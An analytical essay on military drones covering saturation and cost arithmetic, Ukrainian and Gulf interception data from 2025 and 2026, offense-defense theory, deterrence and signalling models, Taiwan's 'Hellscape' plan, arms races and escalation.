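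Speed favours the attacker. Drones that fly three times as fast cross the same area in about 13 minutes. Crews that need ten minutes per attempt then get only one each, and about 420 of the 500 attackers arrive. Even crews with the faster software get only two attempts, and 340 arrive. Both figures would be higher after allowing for interceptors that are too slow to catch a jet.

### Interceptor drones

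Most Ukrainian interceptors were flown by hand until recently. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company Odd Systems was testing its own model, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian interceptors still lacked the AI found in Merops, an American interceptor from Eric Schmidt's company. Software has an advantage in the final seconds of an interception because Russian attack drones have begun to dodge, and a pilot who sees the dodge over a delayed video link reacts late.

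In June 2026 Ukraine announced that it had shot down a Shahed over Kharkiv region with an interceptor that automated 95 percent of the engagement. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, says that the operator selects the target with one click, the interceptor flies to it, and the software recognises the target and steers in as the distance closes. A person still picks the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, with terminal guidance over a longer stretch than usual.

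The 95 percent figure describes how much of the work the software does, not how often interceptors hit their targets, and Fedorov gave no number of attempts. He did not say how many interceptors one operator can run at once, which is the figure that matters most for stopping a raid. The automation also helps against the jammers Russia has started fitting to its attack drones to defeat cheap interceptors, because an interceptor that can finish the chase by itself is harder to stop by jamming.

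### What each side's losses cost

The price of the attacking drone is fairly well known. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) gives $35,000 for a Geran-2, the Russian-built Shahed, down from $200,000 when Russia imported them. Middle East Eye quotes an estimate of $20,000 to $50,000 for the Iranian original. According to Small Wars Journal, a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $3.9 million, the price of about 111 Geran-2s. The newsletter Broad Horizon puts Ukrainian interceptor drones at $1,000 to $2,500. That price is second-hand, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change the conclusion that these interceptors cost less than the drones they target.

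On price alone, the defender has a large advantage against the Geran-2. If an interceptor costs $2,500 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, destroying one drone costs about $3,100 on average. Even if only one interceptor in ten hit, the average would be $25,000, still less than the price of the drone.

But comparing prices leaves out the damage done by the drones that get through. A raid of 500 Geran-2s costs Russia $17.5 million whether or not they arrive, since none comes back. The last column below shows how much damage each arriving drone must do, on average, before the raid has cost the defender more than the attacker. For simplicity, the calculation uses an 80 percent success rate for Patriots too.

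| Defence against 500 Geran-2s | Cost of interceptors | Drones that arrive | Damage per arrival at which the attacker comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 interceptor drones | $1 million | 180 | about $92,000 |
| 600 interceptor drones | $1.5 million | 20 | $800,000 |
| 600 Patriot missiles | $2.34 billion | 20 | None needed |

A drone that hits a transformer or an oil tank can easily do more than $92,000 of damage, so the defender with 400 interceptors is probably losing money even though its weapons are cheap. If the defender has 600 interceptors, the attacker needs accurate hits on valuable targets to gain. A defender using Patriots loses money even if no drone gets through.

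Interceptors also have to be in the right place. A country that does not know which city a raid will target must keep 600 interceptors near each one, along with radars and crews. At $2,500 each, interceptors for 11 cities would cost less than the one raid, so their price is not the obstacle. Crews and radars are harder to add, and the prices above leave out the radars. They also leave out lives, and the same sum matters more to a small economy than to a large one.

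### Russian raids on Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

Zaichenko's *Evolution of threat* reports that Russia launched nearly 55,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in 2025, five times as many as in 2024, and that Ukraine destroyed 85.8 percent of them. Even at that rate, Ukraine did not destroy about 7,800. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* gives a hit rate close to 20 percent for a month in 2025 with 5,300 launches, a significant rise on the year before.

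Decoys make interception rates hard to interpret. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which only 3,065 were strike drones. If Ukraine stopped 85 percent of the launches, about 770 drones got through. The rate would be the same whether all of those were decoys or all were armed, but if all were armed, a quarter of the strike drones got through.

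*A war of drones*, by the Ukrainian data journalists Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), tracks launches and interceptions week by week. Interceptor drone sorties rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, lost most of them, and launched noticeably fewer afterwards.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped fell. One model, the Geran-4, reaches 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. By September Ukrainian engineers had new interceptors for jet drones, which Mukhina (2026), in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*, describes as promising in tests but not yet scaled up. That month Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of the jet drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone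 kill rate just hit 55%*. In October Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*, reported that Ukraine had intercepted up to 80 percent in some attacks, with help from F-16 and Mirage fighters. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, gives a rate of 77 percent for the last full week of November.

The trend is probably real, but the October figure covers only the Geran-4 and the November one covers a single week. Data for the whole month give a steadier picture. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) adds up the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports.

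| November 2026 | Launched | Shot down | Share shot down | Got past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered drones | 2,809 | 2,062 | 73% | 747 |
| Propeller drones and decoys | 3,612 | 3,222 | 89% | 390 |
| All | 6,421 | 5,284 | 82% | 1,137 |

Jet-powered drones made up 44 percent of launches and two thirds of the drones that got past Ukraine's defences. These are Ukraine's own counts, and a government under bombardment has reason to report success. The counts also contain mistakes, since the same tally lists at least 194 missiles shot down out of at least 159 launched. Some of the 1,137 drones that got past may have crashed in fields, so that number is an upper limit on hits.

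Russia may keep investing in attack drones. Zoria reports that, according to President Zelensky, internal Russian documents allocate $12 billion to jet drones and loitering munitions for 2027.

### Ukrainian raids on Russia

Russia announces only the drones it has shot down, so outsiders cannot calculate its interception rate. It reported shooting down 15,848 in November. Owl Insight considers the Russian data almost certainly heavily manipulated, because videos keep showing targets on fire.

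Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, about 10 percent of drones get through and hit. If he and the Russian ministry are both right, Ukraine launched some 17,600 drones in November and hit something with about 1,760. I would not rely on either number, but the pattern matches events. Ukrainian drones that carry about 50 kilograms and cruise at 150 kilometres an hour have set fire to refineries as far away as Omsk, 2,500 kilometres from the border, although Russia had strengthened the defences around such plants.

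### Iran's drones and the Gulf states

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested a richer defender, the United Arab Emirates. Iran fired drones and missiles at its Gulf neighbours, about half of them at the UAE. By 8 March the UAE had detected 1,422 drones and intercepted 1,342, or 94 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). By the ceasefire on 8 April it had intercepted 2,256 drones, according to Tel Aviv University's Elrom Center.

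Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, called the Emirati rate "extraordinary" but warned that it hid a costly drain on interceptors. The evidence for the drain is strong, though drones were only part of the cause. The Irish Times' *It's not sustainable* (2026) reports that Gulf states fired Patriots at drones only as a last resort, and sent fighter jets after them to save missiles. Even so, Fox News cites estimates that Bahrain had used up to 87 percent of its Patriots, and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent. Most were presumably fired at ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* judges that Iran used its drones less to destroy military targets than to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up expensive interceptors.

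The Emirati figures also show how an interception rate can mislead. NDTV's *The Curious Reason Iran Eased Down Its 'Drone Swarms' After March 9* points out that the rate dipped to about 88 percent on 9 and 10 March, the lowest of the campaign, while incoming fire fell from over 130 projectiles a day to fewer than 30. At 88 percent, three or four of 30 projectiles get through, compared with about eight of 130 at 94 percent, so the days with the lowest interception rate were among the better ones for damage. NDTV suggests that Iran had switched to small groups, which are harder to detect. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) has a simpler explanation for the fall in launches, which is that American and Israeli strikes reduced Iran's ability to attack. If so, those strikes helped defend the Emirates, and a country without such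 allies should not expect the same result.

### The argument over a drone revolution

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) made the most thorough case against a revolution before Ukraine's mass raids. It describes air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, in which each side tries to detect the other without exposing itself, and argues that drones are still part of this contest. Air defences and jamming can defeat them, so they are unlikely to tip the balance towards attack. They need expensive support and skilled people, so they are unlikely to make weak armies equal to strong ones. Ground troops can still hide from them, so close combat will continue. The article tests these ideas on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, all of which commentators had cited as proof of a revolution.

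The war in Ukraine has confirmed part of this. Fried recalls that the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 destroyed armoured columns early in the war but was then limited to surveillance over the Black Sea because Russian air defences could shoot it down so easily. But Calcara and colleagues studied only drones above 600 kilograms, and their argument assumes that losing exposed aircraft is expensive. Russia lost more than 80 percent of the drones it sent in November 2026 and went on sending them. When an aircraft costs $35,000 and carries nobody, an attacker can accept the losses and does not need to hide it.

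Those who do see a revolution start from that point. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that upsets old principles about concentrating forces. His models include Hughes's salvo equations, devised for naval missile battles, which subtract what a defence can stop from what the attacker fires. The saturation sums above work the same way: once a defence is saturated, every further drone gets through. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can't cope* concludes that Australia could not defend itself against raids on the scale seen in Ukraine. It calls interceptor drones promising but immature, with too little speed and range to cover wide areas. Ukraine's interceptors have since matured against propeller drones, but the objection about speed proved right when jet-powered drones appeared.

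*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides buy more forces. Its model of a ground invasion has ten places where an attacker might strike. The attacker concentrates its forces, while the defender spreads its own evenly because it does not know where the attack will come. Each defending unit cancels two attacking units, and no more than one unit of force fits into any place.

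If both sides have one unit, the attacker puts all of it in one place, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 breaks through. With two units each, 1.2 break through. With four each, 0.8 breaks through again, and with five each, nothing does, because the defender is strong enough everywhere. Although the ratio between the two sides stays the same, adding weapons first helps the attacker exploit gaps and then helps the defender close them.

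Missile defence doesn't follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the formula Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A) for the expected number of hits, where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P an interceptor's chance of success and Q the chance that a missile hits if it isn't intercepted. Doubling both A and D doubles the hits. With 500 attackers, 1,000 interceptors, P at 80 percent and Q at 1, 20 missiles get through, and with twice as many on each side, 40 do. The defender would catch up only if interceptors filled the sky until no path remained open, and missiles would get in each other's way long before that.

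In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe speculated that drones might differ because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they called this "plausible but far from certain". The events of spring 2026 look like the first real evidence for it, since both sides were launching more drones than ever and Russia was the one that eased off. Russia then changed the weapon rather than the number, and the race began again, which a forecast based only on drone numbers would have missed.

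### Why a front line and a city give opposite answers

An attack can fail or succeed with the same share of attackers getting through. In one example, ten armoured vehicles must cross open ground held by an enemy with FPV drones. The defenders send 11 drones at each vehicle, 110 in all, for less than $110,000, and each drone has a 20 percent chance of hitting. Each vehicle has about a 9 percent chance of escaping, so on average about one of the ten arrives unharmed and the assault fails. If 500 drones attack a power grid and the defence stops 91 percent of them, about 45 get through and the raid may well succeed.

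Drones can help the defender on the ground and the attacker against cities at the same time in the same war, because the two kinds of attack require different things. An army that wants territory has to put people and vehicles on it and keep them supplied, so it cannot treat them as expendable. A raid on a city only has to damage its targets. These are large, fixed and marked on maps, and there are so many that the defender must either spread its interceptors thinly or leave some places undefended.

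Evidence from the front is consistent with this. Fried writes that in many sectors tanks have stopped manoeuvring and stay dug in, and that the battlefield is transparent to a depth of 10 to 20 kilometres. The Kyiv School of Economics reported in 2025 that drones engaged 80 to 85 percent of front-line targets, and that Ukrainian pilots could strike anything within 10 kilometres of the line. It also cites a military estimate of $850 per damaged target, which looks low. Even with drones at $350 each, the bottom of Fried's price range, about 40 percent would have to hit, unless reusable bombers bring down the average. But at three times the estimated cost, drones would still be a cheap way to stop a vehicle.

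Drones have not won the war in Ukraine for either side, and Fried calls them a tactical revolution but not yet a strategic one. They favour whoever stays still, which is not always the defender, because troops in trenches need food, ammunition and replacements brought to them. ISW judges in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that months of Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply routes, with fibre-optic drones, Geran-2s and glide bombs, probably enabled advances near Pokrovsk and later Hulyaipole. The strikes opened gaps in Ukrainian positions and drone defences, and Russian infantry slipped through. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Russia had pushed the defender back to the stage where its defences have gaps.

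Whether a claimed improvement favours attack or defence depends on which function has improved and where armies use it. Better terminal guidance on short-range FPV drones mostly helps whoever is holding ground, but it can help the attacker if used against the defender's supply trucks. Navigation without satellite signals on long-range drones mostly helps raids on cities and refineries. Automated interceptors help defend those cities if they are fast enough to catch the drones then in use and have the crews and radars they need.

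An invader crossing water moves slowly and has nowhere to hide. Cogan and Panda apply this reasoning to Taiwan in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* and conclude that drones could strengthen its defence by raising an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. They say this depends on Taiwan buying drones cheaply, continuing to produce them under attack, changing how its forces fight and coping with Chinese countermeasures. China is also building up its own drones, and the ports and power stations Taiwan would need to hold out are fixed targets, which favour the attacker.

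## Judging what a claim does to deterrence

A government deciding whether to attack relies on its own estimate of what the defender's drones would do, and a capability claim affects deterrence by changing that estimate. Whether the claim is true or false, it can help prevent a war only if that government believes it.

### A simple model of the decision to attack

Suppose a government would gain V from a successful attack and lose C from a failed one, and puts its chance of success at p. Its expected gain from attacking is pV − (1 − p)C. If staying at peace brings zero, the government attacks when p is greater than C/(V + C).

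With V at 10 and C at 20, the threshold is two thirds. A government that puts its chance of winning at 0.8 expects 8 − 4 = 4 from attacking, so it attacks. If the defender then announces drones that could sink much of an invasion fleet, and the government lowers its estimate to 0.6, it expects 6 − 8 = −2 and doesn't attack. If a spy later finds that the drones don't work, the estimate goes back to 0.8 and the false claim no longer deters the attack.

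Few opponents believe a claim completely. If this government thinks the announcement is true with probability q, its estimate is 0.8 − 0.2q, which falls below the threshold only when q is above two thirds. When q is 0.5, the estimate is 0.7 and the government still attacks, so deterrence is not proportional to belief.

The opponent's starting point matters as much as the claim. If the prize were worth 40, the threshold would be one third, and a fall in the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6 would change nothing. With the original prize, an opponent that began at 0.5 would not have attacked anyway. Claims about long-range drones usually affect C rather than the chance of success, since they threaten punishment. If the defender could burn enough refineries to raise C from 20 to 50, the threshold would rise to 0.83, and an attacker with a 0.8 chance of success would hold back.

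The model also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by staying at peace, which may not be true for a government that expects its position to get worse. If such a government would lose 5 by waiting, it attacks at any p above one half, so an estimate of 0.6 no longer deters it. Announcements of future weapons can create this expectation. A government that believes its neighbour will have 200,000 drones next year has a reason to attack before then.

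### Four cases

The claim may be true or false, and the opponent may believe or doubt it. The table uses the first set of numbers and assumes that working drones cut the attacker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6.

| Case | Attacker's estimate | True chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real capability, believed | 0.6 | 0.6 | No attack |
| Real capability, doubted | 0.8 | 0.6 | An attack that costs the attacker more than it gains, on average |
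| Unreal capability, believed | 0.6 | 0.8 | No attack until somebody exposes the claim |
| Unreal capability, doubted | 0.8 | 0.8 | An attack, against a defence that doesn't work |

The safest case is a real capability that the opponent believes in, but the opponent will still try to restore its chances of success. It may look for countermeasures or build drones of its own. If the drones could also support an attack, the opponent may fear one and prepare to strike first.

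If an opponent doubts a capability that is real, it may start a war that better information would have prevented, and discover that the defender's drones work only after they have killed people. The defender may also be tempted to demonstrate its drones in a smaller fight beforehand.

A false capability claim looks successful for as long as the opponent believes it. The defender and its allies may come to believe the claim too and buy fewer mines and missiles. Meanwhile, the opponent spends money on countering a weapon that doesn't exist. The defender may also not find out when deterrence has ended, because an opponent that discovers the truth has good reason to keep quiet about it.

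If a state claims a capability it lacks and its opponent doubts it, the claim fails immediately and makes the state's next claim less credible. A government that fell short of earlier promises, as the Pentagon did with Replicator, will find it harder to persuade anyone when its drones do arrive.

### Why governments exaggerate and why they hide

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why two governments that disagree about a weapon usually don't compare evidence and avoid a war, though in principle they could. In its example, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split between $31 and $69. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. The same is true if each puts its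 chances at 75 percent, because each then expects $55 from war.

Both states would gain from correcting such an error, but each also wants the bargain to favor it. Exaggerating its strength may win a state concessions or discourage a challenge, while hiding its strength keeps the chance of surprise and gives its enemy nothing to prepare for. Because the opponent knows this, announcements alone carry little information. Fearon showed that if a state loses nothing by lying, it will announce whatever makes its rival demand least, so the rival learns nothing.

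Costly acts, such as building weapons, mobilising troops or signing an alliance, are more informative than words because a bluffing state might not be willing to carry them out. An opponent therefore learns more about drones from contracts, deliveries and trained crews than from a speech. Fearon warned that costly signals don't remove the danger of war and can increase it, since some of them work by creating a risk of fighting.

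Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as an example of a real capability that the opponent doubted. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their army could almost certainly beat Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own untested army. Japan repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia was confident that Japan would not dare to fight and made no real concessions. Japan could not convince Russia by describing its strength, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans would have spoiled them.

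### Revealing a weapon or keeping it secret

Japan's dilemma is worse for weapons that stop working once the enemy understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make them harder to find. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. If a government keeps such a weapon secret, the weapon deters nobody. If it describes the weapon without proof, the opponent may not believe it, and if it proves the weapon works, the opponent can counter it.

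In 2016 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, summed up American policy as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Green and Long suggest deciding case by case, by asking how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the opponent could respond. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, and kept it secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983 the United States revealed that it could intercept Soviet air defence radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence force was slow to change. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, reached a similar conclusion about long peacetime rivalries, that states are more likely to reveal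 a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the rival may not be able to respond.

An enemy who watches a demonstration can learn how far away the drone locks on, which targets it prioritizes and what confuses it, and can then counter its software easily and cheaply with paint, smoke or plywood decoys. But the software is also easy to replace, and if its maker retrains the recognition model every few weeks, secrets about the current version would soon lose their value anyway. A sensible government would therefore hide the details of the current version and show its more lasting strengths, which are its production, its trained crews and the speed at which it can update the software.

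Even a government willing to show everything would struggle to prove what its drones can do autonomously, because neither the airframe nor film of an attack reveals what the software did. Foreign observers at a trial would have to trust that nobody was steering and that the organisers had not tuned the software to the targets on the range. Letting them read the code would allow them to check, but it would also reveal what an enemy needs. Combat is more convincing, but it also gives secrets away, as it did when Russia flew drones with unencrypted computers over Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine, by contrast, kept Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian bomber bases, secret until the drones took off, so the capability surprised Russia but could not have deterred it.

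Governments can try to reveal what a weapon achieves while hiding how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft were real, and apparently fed Soviet intelligence false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system to counter them. A drone maker could similarly publish results and keep its method secret. This works best on an enemy already at war, which can check the claim against its own losses. A government watching from another continent can judge the claim only from the published results and the maker's reasons for publishing them.

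### Does cheap, unmanned force make threats more credible?

A working weapon deters an opponent only if they expect its owner to use it. Strategists have long argued that a government shows its resolve by accepting costs and risks. Sending soldiers to a threatened border is convincing because they could be killed if the government is bluffing. Drones put no pilot at risk, which suggests that a threat to use them shows very little resolve.

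The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) argued that cheap signals might coerce opponents better than "boots on the ground". As quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), she reasoned that a country shows its resolve by keeping a war going. America's enemies used to expect that public pressure would eventually bring its troops home. Losing drones doesn't kill troops, so an enemy can no longer count on outlasting the United States. Zegart later surveyed foreign military officers and found that they thought costly signals less credible than the theory assumes, though officers answering a questionnaire may judge differently from leaders facing a crisis.

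*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) gives the clearest way to decide between these views. In its model, a state is willing to fight if pv − c is greater than zero, where p is the probability of winning, v is the value of the prize, and c is the cost of the war, which the state bears whether it wins or loses. Suppose p is 0.8 and v is 10, so pv is 8. If a war with soldiers costs 9, the state's threat to fight is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 3, the state would fight, and an opponent who knows this should take the threat seriously. The lower cost of the war makes the threat credible, even though making the threat costs almost nothing.

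This works against a weak opponent. A strong one can burn refineries and cities in return, so most of c comes from losses other than the attacker's soldiers. Drones might then lower c only from 30 to 28, and the threat would be as empty as before. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that states facing strong rivals will still need costly signals. They also argue that in crises over specific issues, as drones replace soldiers, stationing troops in harm's way looks like too great a risk for the matter at stake. Governments are then likely to stake their reputations on threats instead, which in some cases makes war more likely.

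Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* presents Zegart's argument as applying in at least one important circumstance, when a state with armed drones confronts states or groups without them, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. But opponents without drones are becoming rare. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023.

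Drones have a mixed record even against weak groups. According to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto found that armed drones do heavy damage to terrorist groups but are poor at coercion, because they make it harder to send clear, credible threats and assurances of restraint. A group that expects drone attacks whatever it does has no reason to give in.

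Resolve matters a great deal when a country promises to defend another, and less when it defends its own territory, since few opponents doubt that it would fight there. General Clark of the U.S. Army told a May 2026 conference that "we should never send a soldier when we can send an unmanned system" (Defense One, 2026). That is good advice for keeping soldiers alive, but a force made up only of drones is a weaker promise to an ally than one with Americans in it, because Washington could lose all the drones and still decide to stay out of the war.

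### The "Hellscape" plan for Taiwan

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy's 'Hellscape' in Detail* quotes his plan to use "a number of classified capabilities" to make the invaders miserable for a month, which would buy time for other forces. The plan is deterrence by denial. The United States has made the drones' existence public but kept the details secret.

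Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) argue in the CNAS report *Hellscape for Taiwan* that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. American forces outside Taiwan would need long-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer. Their proposed defence begins about 80 kilometres from the coast, where long-range aerial, surface and underwater drones damage ships and use up their interceptors. Between 40 and 5 kilometres out, mines slow the landing craft and one-way attack drones hit them. Short-range drones cover the last 5 kilometres and the beaches.

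An invasion would be vulnerable to this. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,115 that the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. China would have to cross repeatedly, and every ship lost would reduce the number of troops it could carry on later crossings. Even so, Pettyjohn and Campbell say only that it may be possible to blunt, if not defeat, an invasion.

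Most of the drones Taiwan plans to buy don't exist yet. CNAS (2026) put Taiwan's output at 8,000 to 10,000 a year, while Ukraine was making some 200,000 a month. Taiwan's government plans to buy 208,200 coastal attack drones, according to 愛傳媒's *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a report in The Economist. At the earlier rate, that order would take 21 to 26 years. In August Taiwan's parliament passed a law providing about 240 billion Taiwan dollars over six years, which should shorten that time. But a co-chair of the government's expert group on drones estimated that an intense war would require 4 million drones.

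The United States is short of drones as well. Michael Horowitz, who worked on drone policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, told The Economist that most American unmanned systems were still experimental. In *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, his April 2026 statement to the Senate, Paparo (2026) asked for more low-cost drones and wrote that production timelines did not match the rate of use or the threat. An American commander who wants money from Congress has to describe the shortage in public, where Beijing can read about it. This weakens the deterrent in the short run, though it also makes his other statements easier to believe.

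The software isn't ready either. GovAI finds that today's drones cannot consistently carry out the unsupervised missions such plans assume. Hellscape is therefore a claim about a future capability, based on a few weapons that already exist.

China's public reaction is a poor guide to what its leaders believe, because Beijing would want to sound undeterred whether or not it was worried. Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, a study for the U.S. Naval War College, reports that a defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocate Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell", and that military media called the United States a "paper tiger". Easton also found that many Chinese military experts took the idea seriously and some proposed laser weapons for ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. He concludes that the authorities find the ideas disquieting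 but are probably not convinced that they have succeeded. In the model's terms, China probably treats the claim as possible and may not have lowered its estimate enough to matter.

American resolve is the other uncertainty. The National Defense University's *Taming the Hegemon* judges that stronger American promises would add little because the Chinese military already expects the United States to intervene, but it warns that China's civilian leaders might become more optimistic than their officers. They have some reason to. According to the Taiwanese summary, President Trump questioned the need to fight across the Pacific when he visited Beijing in May 2026. More drones would not settle this doubt. That is an argument for Pettyjohn and Campbell's version, in which Taiwan would fly the drones itself.

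The schedule also creates a risk. The Pentagon wants its 200,000 cheap drones by 2027, the year by which Xi Jinping reportedly expects his forces to be ready to invade. If China's leaders believed that the strait would be much harder to cross in 2029, the waiting cost in the model would rise. Nothing in Easton's findings suggests that they believe this now, but a government can reduce the risk by announcing drones when they reach units rather than years ahead.

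### Zhuhai and General Caine's warning

Chinese weapons displays put other governments in the opponent's position. Airshow China opened in Zhuhai on 7 December 2026. The weaponry hall alone had more than 460 items, with a wider variety of unmanned systems than before, according to China Military Online's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026). *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) describes drones designed for mass production and swarming, larger drones armed with small missiles that state media call hypersonic, and fighters that can fly with or without a pilot.

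The Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026), a Chinese newspaper commentary, uses the language of deterrence, presenting the event as a show of strength "for a more stable world". It stresses that China now links its weapons into systems instead of showing off individual aircraft. But visitors can inspect only the aircraft, not the software and radio links that connect them. Some exhibits are prototypes, and others would need sensors and command networks that visitors cannot test.

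A foreign defence executive following the developments closely said that "at a certain point military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous". This is a reasonable rule for planning, since being unprepared for a real weapon could be far worse than preparing for an imaginary one. It is a bad rule for judging evidence, because a government that always assumes the worst will be fooled by every display. One way to handle this is to separate measures that are useful whether or not the Chinese drones work, such as interceptors and well-hidden depots, from those that make sense only if the drones do work, such as attacking first or placing a large order for matching weapons.

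The same distinction applies to a warning from General Dan Caine, America's top officer. Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, reports that Caine told an air force conference on 16 September that American commanders must assume that their formations "will be hunted by autonomous systems". His example was FPV drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to keep flying towards their targets after the link fails. That is terminal guidance, and a person has usually chosen the target. Headlines could easily turn his warning into a claim that autonomous weapons are already hunting soldiers everywhere.

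The warning is sound as an instruction to his own officers, because troops who have practised hiding from autonomous drones will also be better at hiding from piloted ones. Its audience also included Congress, which still had to decide on the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomous weapons, and rival governments, which could take it as a sign that American formations are vulnerable or are adapting. An analyst shouldn't count it as evidence of what any particular enemy drone can do.

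### How claims feed arms races

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a well-known case of a false claim driving an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, but he could not show them without revealing the flights.

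Satellites then photographed the launch sites. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States publicly announced its lead the next month but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev's bluff had helped create a real missile gap in America's favor. Some historians think he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to close it.

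A drone gap could last longer than a missile gap, because satellites can count launch sites but can't show how many drones in a warehouse can choose their own targets. It could also widen faster. A factory can make thousands of drones in the time it takes to dig one missile silo, so a government that believes a rival's claim can respond within months, and the rival can then point to that response as proof that it needs more drones.

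Governments sometimes want this effect. In *Selective Disclosure*, Thomas Mahnken argues that a state can reveal just enough about a weapon to make a competitor spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. Easton reports that some Chinese observers suspect Hellscape is a ploy to impose costs on China as well as a war plan. One flaw in the tactic is that lasers China builds to stop drones that don't exist would also work against real ones.

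Arms races can also start from real evidence. Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up competition in military AI by showing what works and spreading it, and they say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging battlefield knowledge. They add that the effect on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. They judge the direction of the effect but not its size.

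A claim's effect on deterrence depends partly on the range of the drones. Short-range drones that can attack landing craft off a Taiwanese beach threaten China only if it invades. Drones that can fly 1,000 kilometres could also hit Chinese ports and airfields, so China has a reason to respond to a claim about them even if it has no plan to attack.

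## Judging whether a drone incident will escalate

Even when two states are not at war, one may shoot down the other's reconnaissance drone, or an attack drone may stray over the border and explode in a village. Officials then have a few hours to judge whether the incident will pass or lead to more fighting. Scholars make two claims about drones that support opposite judgments.

### Easier to start and easier to stop

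According to *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, many critics think that combat drones will make political leaders too willing to authorise wars. A government that would not risk a crew over disputed territory may send a drone there. Amy Zegart argues that the low cost of drones makes threats to use them more credible. That low cost also makes the threats more tempting to carry out.

The other claim is that drones make a crisis easier to stop. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) calls this "remote-controlled restraint". A government that has lost a drone has no dead crew to avenge and no prisoners to bring home. It can choose not to retaliate, or even pretend the drone wasn't its own.

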